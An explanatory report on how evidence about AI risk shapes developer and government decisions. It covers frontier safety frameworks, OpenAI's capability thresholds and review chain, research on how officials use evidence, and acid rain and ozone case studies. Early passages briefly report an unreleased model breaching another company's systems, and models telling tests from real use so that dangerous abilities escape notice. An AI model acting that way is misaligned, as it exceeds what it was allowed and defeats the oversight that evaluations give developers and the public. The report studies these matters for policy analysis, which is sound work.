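# When Evidence About AI Risk Changes What Developers and Governments Do

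## What is evidence about AI risk, and how can we tell that it changed a decision?

Evidence about AI risk is information about harm that artificial intelligence systems have caused or could cause. Most of the evidence discussed here concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build and sell them. People gather this evidence largely to help those companies, and the governments that oversee them, decide what to do. For about half a century, researchers have studied whether and how officials use scientific findings, mostly in health, education and environmental policy, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

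### Kinds of evidence and who produces them

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, using questions that domain experts wrote for each stage from the first idea to the release of the agent. To draw out the most the model can do, the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to get work out of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may escape notice before release.

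An incident report is a record of a harm or near-harm that an AI system caused or contributed to. One example is OpenAI's account of how one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike an evaluation, an incident report can show that something happened outside a planned test, but a single report provides little evidence of how often to expect the same thing.

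An assessment is an organised effort to gather and judge existing knowledge for decision makers. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, by Clark, Mitchell and Cash, adds that an assessment is formal enough for an outsider to identify its participants, products and the authority behind it, and that its results are public, unlike private advice to a minister or a chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report* fits this description. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the 2026 edition, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

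Developers run evaluations on their own models and also contract outside testers. OpenAI's framework provides for third-party testing when the company judges that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Governments also have testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The UK institute also helped run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, so one body can produce more than one kind of evidence. Expert panels write most assessments. Incident reports can come from developers, victims, journalists or court filings.

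The value of a finding depends partly on who produced it. A developer has full access to its model and a commercial interest in the result, while an outside tester usually has less of both. Decision makers consider this when they judge whether a finding is relevant to them (which researchers call salience), technically sound (credibility) and fairly produced (legitimacy).

### The decisions at stake

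A developer that receives a worrying result can stop or delay training, hold back a release, restrict access to chosen customers, add safeguards such as filters and monitoring, or rewrite its own rules. A government can run its own tests on the model, restrict the model's use or sale, pass laws, or do nothing.

Doing nothing belongs on the list because it is often a considered choice. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. An official who reads the evidence and decides to wait has used it, but people outside the office may be unable to tell whether the official read it.

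Reassuring findings raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a company would have held a model back for three months, but its managers release it on schedule because of a clean test result. The evidence changed the decision, but outsiders see only a launch on the planned date. Studies that count only pauses and new rules will miss such cases.

### How a framework turns a result into an action

Most large developers have tried to decide in advance how they will respond to certain findings. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, called a capability threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

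OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

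Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. If the group decides it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and how well they work, and the group recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

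The company's obligations depend on the threshold. A High rating in cybersecurity calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. The 2025 text is stricter about a Critical rating, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model when it wrote this. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI gave its Astra model the first Critical rating.

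Each step still requires judgement. Test scores inform the decision on a threshold, but the advisory group also weighs "the totality of available evidence". It also decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the leadership can overrule it. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must say so publicly, the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and its own protections must stay stronger than the rival's. A company can also change its rules. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its own by July.

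Frameworks also differ in how much they commit developers to doing. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, compared 12 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 included safeguards on release, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The wording of these commitments matters too. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not make the model safer, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

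Some of these promises are now backed by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to serve as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its safety rules under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

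### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

A threshold that forces a halt is the most direct way for a finding to change a decision, but research on other fields suggests that such direct effects are rare. In the 1970s, after years of work with US government agencies, the American scholar Carol Weiss studied how research affects decisions. She described several ways officials use research, and a later scholar, Pelz, set the labels for the ones most often studied (Walker, Vick and colleagues, 2021, *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*).

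In instrumental use, evidence changes a specific decision, as when a developer postpones a launch because of a test result. In conceptual use, evidence changes how someone understands a problem. A legislator who reads an expert report may start to see hacking by AI as a national security issue, and two years later vote differently on a bill that wasn't in the report. In symbolic use, someone cites evidence to justify a decision already made, as when a minister defends a bill drafted last year by pointing to an incident from last week.

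Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned research to settle policy. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of Weiss's 1979 article, lists the conditions that would all have to be met. People with the authority to decide must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and somebody must have worked out what information is needed. The findings must then be clear, well supported, and suited to the circumstances of the decision. They must also arrive while the decision makers are considering the issue, make sense to them, and not conflict with strong political interests.

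A frontier safety framework looks like an attempt to arrange most of the circumstances on this list in advance. It specifies the decision, who makes it, what information they need and when they get it. It cannot remove opposing interests. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls such arrangements "imposed use", meaning that a rule obliges people to apply research. Such rules covered very little at the time. The council estimated that evidence-based programmes took less than 0.2 percent of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

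Surveys of officials mostly support Weiss's view that conceptual use is important. *Looking for interaction*, a survey of Dutch local health officials, found it more common than the other types. But the types can occur together. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three played a significant role at once. The types are also hard for an observer to tell apart. Walker and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can separate conceptual from symbolic use without measuring what people think, and the National Research Council doubts that officials could distinguish the two even in their own case. The labels therefore suit particular uses of a finding better than whole decisions. For example, a company's safety team may change its mind because of a test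 while its press office cites the same test to explain a delay that had another cause.

Symbolic use has some value of its own. The council observes that once one side in a dispute argues from evidence, its opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged.

### How to tell that a finding made the difference

In their study of environmental assessments, Clark and colleagues defined influence as the ability to get governments and others to adopt policies and behaviour that they would not have adopted otherwise. Nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. A company that delays a model after a bad test may have already planned the delay, or may be short of computing power. A finding and a decision can also share a cause. A model that is suddenly better at hacking will produce alarming test results and, separately, make customers nervous and prompt questions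 from legislators.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample, because developers tend to announce the findings they acted on. A finding that managers read and shelved may never become public, so a collection of known cases will probably make evidence look more influential than it is.

The cases in later sections go through the same five checks.

Timing is the first thing to check because it can rule out a claim that a finding changed a decision. If the company made its decision before anybody had the finding, the finding did not cause it. The relevant date is when the decision makers first learned of the result, which may be weeks before publication. However, protections that predate the formal result may still be a response to earlier, rougher evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, staff should begin work on safeguards when a model merely seems likely to cross a threshold.

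The next check is whether the people who made the decision cited the finding, and where they cited it. Internal minutes or sworn testimony are stronger evidence than a press release, because a company that is merely running late has a strong motive to describe the delay as responsible. A stated reason is also more believable when it embarrasses the person giving it.

Rival explanations come next and deserve the most weight. This means listing what else could have caused the same action (a competitor's launch, a new law, a lawsuit, a shortage of chips, an election) and looking for facts that would distinguish between the explanations. It helps to compare the case with a similar product or company that faced the same pressures without the finding, if one exists.

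How much a developer or government gives up by acting shows how much weight the evidence carried. Adding a paragraph to a policy document takes little effort, and a company might do it for appearances. Appearances are a harder explanation to accept when the company gives up revenue or lets a rival get ahead. An action that requires little sacrifice may still be a real response, so the small sacrifice weakens the case that the evidence changed the decision but doesn't refute it.

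The last question is whether the change lasted. A restriction that ends as soon as press coverage fades changed little. If it ends because someone fixed the problem and tested the fix, the evidence was still influencing decisions when the restriction ended.

An invented example shows how the checks work together. A company plans to release a model on 1 June. On 10 May an outside tester reports that the model broke into a simulated office network in 6 of 20 attempts. The previous model had failed every time. On 14 May the company postpones the release to 1 July and announces that only vetted customers can use the model's hacking-related functions. Its statement cites the test.

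The test can explain at most the last 16 days of the 30-day delay, even though the announcement came only four days after the report. An internal schedule dated 2 May already showed the launch slipping to 15 June because of a chip shortage. The public statement doesn't mention the shortage, which is a reason to give it less weight. The minutes of the 14 May meeting are more useful. They show the managers discussing the tester's report and adopting the vetting because of it.

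A comparison supports one of the rival explanations, the chip shortage. The company's image generator, which runs on the same hardware and had no worrying test result, was also delayed until 15 June, but then went on sale to everybody. So the shortage explains the first two weeks of delay but none of the vetting. No law required vetting, and no competitor had introduced it. Vetting also meant turning away customers who were ready to pay, a loss the company could have avoided, unlike any loss from waiting for chips.

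In September the company adds a filter. The tester repeats the 20 attempts, all of them fail, and the company ends the vetting, so the restriction lasts as long as the problem. On these facts, the finding changed who could use the model, which is an instrumental use, and probably lengthened the delay by about two weeks. The company also attributed the first two weeks of the delay to the test, but that use was symbolic. If the company had instead dropped the vetting in July, a week after a rival launched a similar model without any, the conclusion about the delay would be the same, but the finding would have led to only a few weeks of restricted access.

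## What makes a scientific assessment influential?

In the 1990s researchers based at Harvard University studied why governments act on some scientific assessments and ignore others. Their Global Environmental Assessment project produced the three-part test of salience, credibility and legitimacy that many people who study scientific advice still use. The project covered international assessments of problems such as climate change, biodiversity loss and acid rain. From the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s scientists completed two or three assessments a year on climate, ozone and acid rain alone. By 2003 large assessments were under way on at least a dozen issues, but only a few teams had compared them systematically.

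### How the project worked

Existing theories disagreed about how much influence to expect from scientific assessments. Some scholars thought officials weigh the costs and benefits of their options and welcome new information, so an assessment would answer their questions. Others thought officials have little time, settle for choices that are good enough, and treat science as one input into a long political argument. Many scholars of international relations were even more doubtful, because governments tend to suspect that information from other governments is meant to manipulate them.

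Clark and colleagues, who led the work, could not tell from any of this when to expect science to matter, so they worked inductively. Researchers took a set of cases, judged how much influence each assessment had had, and looked for the reasons. They soon decided that counting only changes in policy and behaviour would miss slow or indirect effects, so they also looked for changes in who took part in a debate, what those people wanted and believed, and how they described the problem. This wider definition captures more real influence, but it also makes it easier to find some influence in almost any case.

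Midway through the project, the researchers decided that in almost every case they should study the process around a report, which mattered more than the report itself. They had first expected the content of the reports, and the ties between authors and readers, to explain most of the differences in influence. In the process around a report, scientists, officials and others choose questions, gather data, argue, and explain results to one another, both before and after publication. People who take part can change their views long before there is a report to read.

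Many of the people an assessment is supposed to help never see the report. Cash and Clark (2001) remark in *From Science to Policy* that few farmers are likely to read a complete report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body. Farmers hear about climate change from agricultural advisers, seed companies and local media, whom they already trust on other matters. Cash and Clark also expect the same findings to have different effects depending on whether they come from the IPCC, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace.

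The midterm review also convinced the researchers that, besides being scientifically sound, an assessment had to seem relevant and fair to its users. They reexamined their cases with all three attributes in mind and added new cases about local decisions. The resulting book has nine case chapters.

### Three judgements, made by different people

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines the attributes most fully. Salience is the relevance of information to choices that a person faces or that affect them. Information can lack salience because it arrives too early or too late, is too broad or too narrow, or describes a whole region when the decision concerns one valley. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will start, which even an accurate forecast of the season's total rainfall doesn't show.

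Information is credible to a person if they think it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most decision makers can't check a climate model themselves, so they rely on proxies, such as the experts' reputation or the organisation's track record. Credibility is hard to establish when experts disagree, partly because people who dislike a conclusion will draw attention to the disagreement.

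Legitimacy is whether people think the process was unbiased and politically and procedurally fair. They judge this by who took part and how the organisers chose participants and produced, checked and released the information. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned the shortage of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. Even a relevant and technically sound assessment can fail if people believe that nobody considered their concerns, because they may refuse to act on the result.

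Credibility, relevance and fairness are judgements that particular people make, so a report can be credible to one audience and not to another. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with a state geological survey's study of an aquifer, an underground layer of rock that holds water. State officials trust the study because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and other scientists have reviewed the work, but local landowners doubt it because the geologists don't know the conditions on their land. People are also more inclined to find information credible, relevant or fair when others already do.

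### Thresholds and trade-offs

Cash and colleagues claim that each attribute has a threshold. If an important audience judges that an assessment falls below any one threshold, it will probably ignore the assessment, however well it does on the other two attributes.

The project's best-known failure is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The United Nations Environment Programme presented it in November 1995 to the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on conserving species and ecosystems. It was more than 1,000 pages long, over 1,500 scientists took part, and reviewers mostly praised it. Cash and Clark report that the treaty's members largely ignored it. One participating scientist said it "sank like a lead balloon". Individual countries did not use it as a source for their own conservation work, and some, particularly developing countries, were hostile to it.

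Cash and Clark give several reasons. The treaty's members were deeply divided over what role a scientific assessment should have, and some refused to accept any outside assessment. Much of the assessment dealt with questions that had no bearing on policy. The organisers put nearly all their effort into the written report and talked little with its intended readers, partly because they wanted to keep politics out of the science. They also did little to connect global findings to national and local concerns, although species loss and conservation happen in particular places. The large number of scientists and careful peer review already gave the assessment a strong claim to credibility, and more review would not have made it more relevant to the negotiators.

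The thresholds can also differ between issues and shift over time. When the US government assessed the effects of climate change on the country, the organisers first asked regional groups which topics to cover, to make the work more relevant and fair. They later handed it to a smaller set of experts to make it more credible.

The paper also claims that efforts to raise one attribute often lower another. For example, conventional plant breeders kept farmers out of their trials because they feared that involving them would make the experiments impossible to standardise and lead other scientists to doubt the results. Their work stayed credible to scientists, but the crops did not suit local conditions and lacked qualities that farmers wanted, such as tasting good and storing well. Farmers also had no say in the research. By 2002, breeders at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center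 were trying several ways of sharing the work with farmers, but it was too early to know the effects.

An effort to raise one attribute may also raise another. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, scientists estimated their size using catch rates from the offshore fleet, which pointed to a healthy population. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer fish, but the scientists had no comparable way to include their observations. The inshore fishermen considered the process unfair and doubted the results. Including their observations could have made the process fairer and also improved the science by supplying missing data. The Canadian fisheries department later opened its assessments to more of the people concerned, and preliminary interviews suggested that this had improved both legitimacy and credibility.

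Inviting the fishing industry into an assessment could bring in observations that the scientists lack, or it could convince everyone else that the industry had bought the result. Cash and colleagues list both effects and admit that they have no formula for balancing them. Their framework helps an organiser see what could go wrong with an invitation, but it does not predict whether inviting the industry will do more good than harm.

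### Water models in Nebraska and Texas, forecasts in southern Africa

The High Plains Aquifer supplies water to farms and ranches across much of the central United States, and there are growing signs that they pump too much. In southwest Nebraska, the manager of a local water district and a county extension agent (a farm adviser affiliated with the state university) organize a collaboration, begun in the 1970s, that builds computer models of the aquifer. Farmers and state officials choose the questions, such as what would happen to the aquifer if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. The US Geological Survey contributes modelling skill and peer review, university researchers add economics and agronomy, and district technicians measure local wells.

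The manager and the agent both answer to more than one side. A locally elected board can fire the manager, who must also follow state regulations. The agent answers to a local board and a university department. Cash and colleagues call bodies that link researchers and users in this way "boundary organisations". The go-betweens let farmers influence the questions while leaving the scientists in charge of the methods. This reduces the conflict between relevance and credibility that the plant breeders faced.

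Several districts in Texas had no such arrangement. By the late 1990s their managers knew they needed to regulate pumping, but they had few ties to university researchers, the Geological Survey or state officials. They lacked the information to convince local people that regulation was worthwhile, or to work out which kind would be most effective. They then began building the relationships that Nebraska already had.

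This comparison is useful because the Texas managers wanted to act, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the lack of models. But it is better evidence of how people produce useful information than of what that information changes. Cash and colleagues don't report how much less water Nebraska's farmers pumped because of the models. They also don't rule out that other differences between the districts, such as their legal powers or budgets, explain why Nebraska was ahead.

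Forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that changes rainfall around the world, provide another comparison. On US-affiliated Pacific islands, a centre founded in 1994 holds regular meetings between climate modellers and local managers of water, farming and emergencies. The managers explain what they need to know and supply local measurements of rainfall and streams. The modellers use this information to forecast, for instance, how rainfall will differ between two sides of an island. The managers find such forecasts more believable partly because the forecasts contain familiar details and local data.

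Southern Africa had no equivalent body. A research institute in New York tried to fill part of the gap, but it struggled as a foreign organisation and needed local partners. Forecasts reached farmers late, and many farmers did not know how to interpret them. Forecasters were also unsure how to explain probabilities. This mattered because a farmer who hears "60 percent chance of a dry season" as "it will be dry" may stop trusting forecasts after one wet year. For the project's book, Anthony Patt studied farmers in Zimbabwe, only some of whom used the forecasts directly when deciding what to plant.

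Some farmers may also have lacked the means to act on a forecast. This is a problem for the framework, because a farmer may find a forecast relevant, sound and fair but still plant the same crop if they can't afford different seed. Clark and colleagues recognised this, and one of their conclusions is that influence depends on building people's capacity to contribute to assessments and understand them. But a farmer who understands a forecast may still be unable to pay for the changes it implies.

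### When the political moment matters more

Researchers had assessed climate change since the 1970s with little effect on policy. In 1985, scientists assessed it again at a meeting in Villach, Austria, and their conclusions helped move the greenhouse effect from the scientific agenda to the political one. Wendy Torrance, who wrote the book's chapter on these assessments, considered both their content and the politics around them, and attributed most of the difference in influence to the politics. Stacy VanDeveer came to a similar view about the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe.

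If they are right, the organisers of an earlier climate meeting could have done everything well and still had little effect. This fits the framework if we say that Villach was more salient, because the definition of salience includes timing and whether a problem is already on decision makers' agendas. But then salience partly describes the state of politics, which no assessment team controls. Advice to "be more salient" is therefore much more useful to a team that has chosen the wrong questions than to one that reports ten years too early.

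### How strong is the evidence?

Clark and colleagues claimed only that meeting all three thresholds "appeared to be a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for influence. They said they meant to explore propositions and leave others to test hypotheses. They chose cases that would broaden their knowledge, which is sensible in exploratory work but makes it hard to say how often the pattern holds. The researchers also often knew which assessments had been influential when they judged how relevant or fair people had found them, and it is easy to spot flaws in an assessment you know has failed.

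*Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a report by Oliver and Pearce for the British Academy, says that the three perceived attributes "determine whether [evidence] is used", a much stronger claim than "necessary, but not sufficient". *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020), co-written by one of the framework's original authors, is more cautious. It examines whether the model still works amid digital technology and "post-truth" politics, and finds that it seems useful, but calls these explorations tentative.

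The claim that the thresholds are necessary is at least testable, because a single influential assessment that its audience considered irrelevant, unsound or unfair would refute it. The project's own book contains a possible example. Noelle Eckley Selin studied assessments of long-lasting toxic chemicals that significantly influenced worldwide negotiations, although they focused on Europe and North America. If delegates from other regions thought the process was unfair but used the results anyway, legitimacy was not necessary in that case. The assessments' limited focus doesn't show what the delegates thought, so we would need evidence of their views at the time.

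Dunn and Laing (2017) challenged the framework more directly in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, drawing on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector. They found that the three attributes predicted these policymakers' concerns poorly, and that credibility and legitimacy were much lower priorities than relevance. They thought the framework mostly reflects scientists' perspective, and proposed four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility.

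The new list overlaps with the old one. Applicability and timing both fall under salience as Cash and colleagues define it, and Dunn and Laing acknowledge that their list in effect counts relevance twice. Their finding about credibility is harder to interpret. Water officials may say little about credibility because they take it for granted, since most of the research they see already comes from people they trust. In that case, research would still have to meet some threshold of credibility, but officials would notice only when a study fell below it. Alternatively, busy officials may not care much how researchers produced a finding, as the interviews appear to show. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to see how officials react to a timely, convenient study from a source they distrust.

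In *What use is CRELE?*, Tangney (2017) replied that interviews of this kind cannot alone establish a framework's worth. He thought Dunn and Laing had repeated some common confusions about the three terms and had overlooked ambiguities in the framework itself. He also warned of dangers in using their list instead. An official with only those four criteria would have no reason to reject a report that was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible but wrong. Tangney concluded that the older framework is flawed but points to appropriate priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

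His argument depends partly on whether the framework is meant to guide what officials ought to consider or to explain why they use some findings and ignore others. Evidence that officials don't consider the things it lists undermines only the explanation. The question of when evidence changes decisions calls for an explanation, so Dunn and Laing's result counts against the framework here, even if their own list would be a poor guide to good government.

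### Can anyone apply the framework without arguing in a circle?

Suppose an analyst says that a government ignored a report because the report was not salient, but the only evidence that it was not salient is that the government ignored it. This argument is circular. Used this way, the framework would fit any outcome, so it can't explain why governments act on some reports and ignore others.

The attributes are hard to measure, as Heink and colleagues pointed out in 2015, which makes this mistake tempting. Describing them in terms of thresholds adds to the problem, because nobody has said where the thresholds are. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a 2024 paper, defines information as usable if it is salient, credible and legitimate enough. Without an independent way to decide what is "enough", an analyst can always set the threshold after learning what happened.

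McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, studied 14 Dutch policy experiments relevant to climate adaptation, meaning temporary field trials of a new policy idea. They surveyed more than 70 people about how credible, salient and legitimate the experiments were. They used these three perceptions as their measure of influence, because effects on actual decisions are so hard to demonstrate, and reported that the experiments generally had medium to high influence. Their survey can therefore show whether an experiment's design changes what people think of it, but not whether a favourable opinion leads anyone to decide differently.

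To avoid circular reasoning, an analyst has to judge an assessment's attributes, such as its legitimacy, from facts that would be the same whether or not the audience acted on it. Cash and Clark's account of the Global Biodiversity Assessment partly meets this standard. Some treaty members had rejected outside scientific assessment during their negotiations, which is evidence about legitimacy that doesn't depend on how they later treated the report. Readers can also check the complaint that the report covered irrelevant questions against its text. Some of the criticism that Cash and Clark quote deserves less weight because it dates from 2000, when people already knew that the assessment had failed.

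The same approach would work for a test of an AI model. To judge salience, an analyst could find out whether the result was relevant to an option the developer's managers still had. To judge credibility, it would help to know whether the managers had accepted the same tester's earlier results, including unwelcome ones. Objections to the test's design count for more as evidence about legitimacy if managers raised them before they knew the result, because objections first raised after a bad score may only reflect displeasure with the score.

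Some findings judged this way will have all three attributes and still change nothing. The framework can't explain why, but an obvious possibility is that decision-makers would lose too much by acting, as Weiss's condition about strong political interests suggests. A fisheries minister can consider a stock assessment relevant, trust the scientists and agree that everyone had a fair hearing, and still refuse to close the fishery because thousands of voters work on the boats.

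## What happened when environmental and health findings were costly to act on?

In the 1980s and 1990s, power companies, chemical manufacturers and surgeons all faced scientific findings that threatened their income. Governments acted on some of these findings and backed away from others. The attributes that Cash and colleagues describe, salience, credibility and legitimacy, explain part of the difference. Much of the rest depended on what action would cost, whether a remedy was available, how well organised the likely losers were, and whether a law required anyone to respond.

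### Acid rain in the United States and Europe

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal turns to acid in the air and can fall in rain far from the chimney. In Scandinavia, this acid rain killed fish in lakes downwind of other countries' power stations. Cutting the emissions meant buying cleaner coal or expensive equipment, so electricity companies, their customers and mines with high-sulphur coal bore the cost, while much of the benefit went to people elsewhere.

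In 1980 the US Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which ran for ten years and cost about half a billion dollars. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, trace how it became disconnected from the decision it was supposed to inform. One of its ten task groups was assigned to compare policy options, with assessments due in 1985, 1987 and 1989. A new director put the money into natural science instead, and the programme disbanded the group. The first assessment came out two years late, and the second and third never appeared. Critics of the first mostly thought the science was excellent but objected to what the executive summary stressed and left out.

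By 1990 Congress was ready to act without NAPAP's final report. J. Laurence Kulp, a former NAPAP research director, wrote during the debate that the bills before Congress would cut sulphur dioxide from coal-burning plants by roughly half, about 10 million tons a year. Congress amended the Clean Air Act that autumn, and NAPAP's conclusions came too late to shape the law. A congressional staffer called the conclusions "totally irrelevant" to it. Pielke and Betsill find that description misleading because the research proved useful on other questions.

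Bad timing made the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) report less relevant to policymakers, but the scientists were not solely to blame. John Knauss, a former head of the US ocean and atmosphere agency, later wrote that the report did not support every part of the Bush administration's plan, and that the administration was therefore not eager to publish it on time. Officials who expect a report to cause trouble can keep it from influencing a vote by delaying its release until afterward.

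European governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979. The first cuts under it, in 1985, were the same for every country: a 30 percent reduction in sulphur. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that negotiators settled on these cuts without a computer model that combined emissions, damage and costs. A uniform cut is easy to understand but wasteful, because a tonne of sulphur does more harm upwind of a sensitive lake than upwind of the open sea, and some countries can remove it much more cheaply than others.

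In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base the next round on critical loads, the most pollution that a soil or lake can take without significant harm. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the idea grew out of requests from industry and negotiators for a sounder basis for cuts. Many scientists were sceptical until workshops with officials persuaded them. Each country then mapped its own critical loads using common manuals, so governments had helped to make the data before anyone used it to ask them for money.

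The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), in Austria, built RAINS, the model that used these maps. RAINS started with each country's emissions, calculated where the sulphur would land, compared the result with the critical loads, and searched for the cheapest combination of cuts that would meet a chosen target. Suppose a forest receives 20 units of sulphur a year and can tolerate 10. Closing 60 percent of that gap, a benchmark that appears in the 1994 sulphur protocol, would reduce the sulphur to 14 units. The cheapest way to do that might be a deep cut at one old power station across the border and almost none at home. Countries accepted very different cuts in 1994, unlike in 1985.

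IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. IIASA developed the model and so has an interest in saying this, but Grennfelt and colleagues also call RAINS the official model behind the 1994 protocol. Grennfelt isn't neutral either, having helped to develop critical loads. Using critical loads still required political decisions about how much harm counts as significant and how much of the gap to close. *Separating analysis from politics*, an article on the European talks, argues that critical loads contained many of the same uncertainties and political decisions as cost-benefit analysis, which negotiators had explored and found of little use. People nonetheless saw critical loads as more reliable and less value-laden.

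As advice to negotiators or legislators, RAINS seems to have succeeded where NAPAP failed. But according to Grennfelt and colleagues, the United States and Canada cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by around 80 percent between 1980 and 2015, and Europe cut its own by at least as much from its peak. The United States made its cuts even though NAPAP's assessment came too late for the vote in Congress. American legislators may have used some of Europe's evidence, since members of Congress toured European research sites before amending the Clean Air Act.

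RAINS also does not explain the whole European decline. Emissions in Eastern Europe fell substantially only after the communist governments lost power and much of the region's industry collapsed, around 1990. Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, found that the 1994 targets were not a great advance on the cuts they estimated countries would have made in their own interest without a treaty. They also concluded that more ambitious targets were unachievable, because each country would have been tempted to let the others pay. RAINS more plausibly changed how countries shared out the cuts than how much they cut in total.

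The American law used a market to lower the cost of acting, whereas Europe used a model. The law gave power companies tradable allowances to emit sulphur dioxide, so a plant facing expensive cuts could pay another plant to make cheaper ones.

### Ozone: a legal duty, and then a substitute

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Restrictions threatened the companies that made CFCs and the many more that used them. In December 1978 the US government banned CFCs in spray cans, where restrictions would hurt least because manufacturers had other propellants, and put off restricting the uses that had no good replacement.

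By then Congress had decided what should happen if the evidence held up. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer in a way that endangers health or welfare. In October 1980 the agency acknowledged the danger from CFCs and proposed an immediate freeze on production. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and Anne Gorsuch, his choice to run the agency, didn't want new rules. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences study suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought. Two members of Congress tried to remove the duty to regulate from the law, but failed.

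In 1983 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, told the EPA that the law obliged it to act on its own 1980 conclusions about CFCs. Some officials wanted to withdraw those conclusions, but several of the agency's scientists refused to argue that CFCs were harmless, and a court could have demanded evidence for that claim. The group sued in November 1984. A new administrator agreed to negotiate early in 1985, and in the settlement the agency promised research, workshops and support for the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty on ozone.

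Pielke and Betsill use these dates to reject the popular explanation that the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole brought the EPA back to the issue. British researchers published the discovery in May 1985, after the administrator had agreed to negotiate. As late as December 1987, the agency still assumed in its proposed rules that CFCs had not caused the hole.

Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have often argued for delay by calling for more evidence. The 1977 law made this argument much less useful, because once the agency had found a danger, officials who wanted to do nothing needed evidence of safety. Pielke and Betsill admit that nobody knows what the Reagan administration would have done without the law, but they think the administration could plausibly have cited uncertainty to keep the United States out of the international talks.

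Other governments also agreed to cut CFCs, and an American statute can't explain why. Britain and France had been more cautious than the United States about restricting CFCs, and earlier assessments had had little influence abroad, partly because American and British panels had recruited only scientists from their own countries. Hundreds of scientists from many countries contributed to the next international assessment, in 1985, whose sponsors included two United Nations bodies and government agencies from Britain, Germany and the United States. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) concludes that this assessment was essential to ending ten years of deadlock. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve the production and consumption of CFCs.

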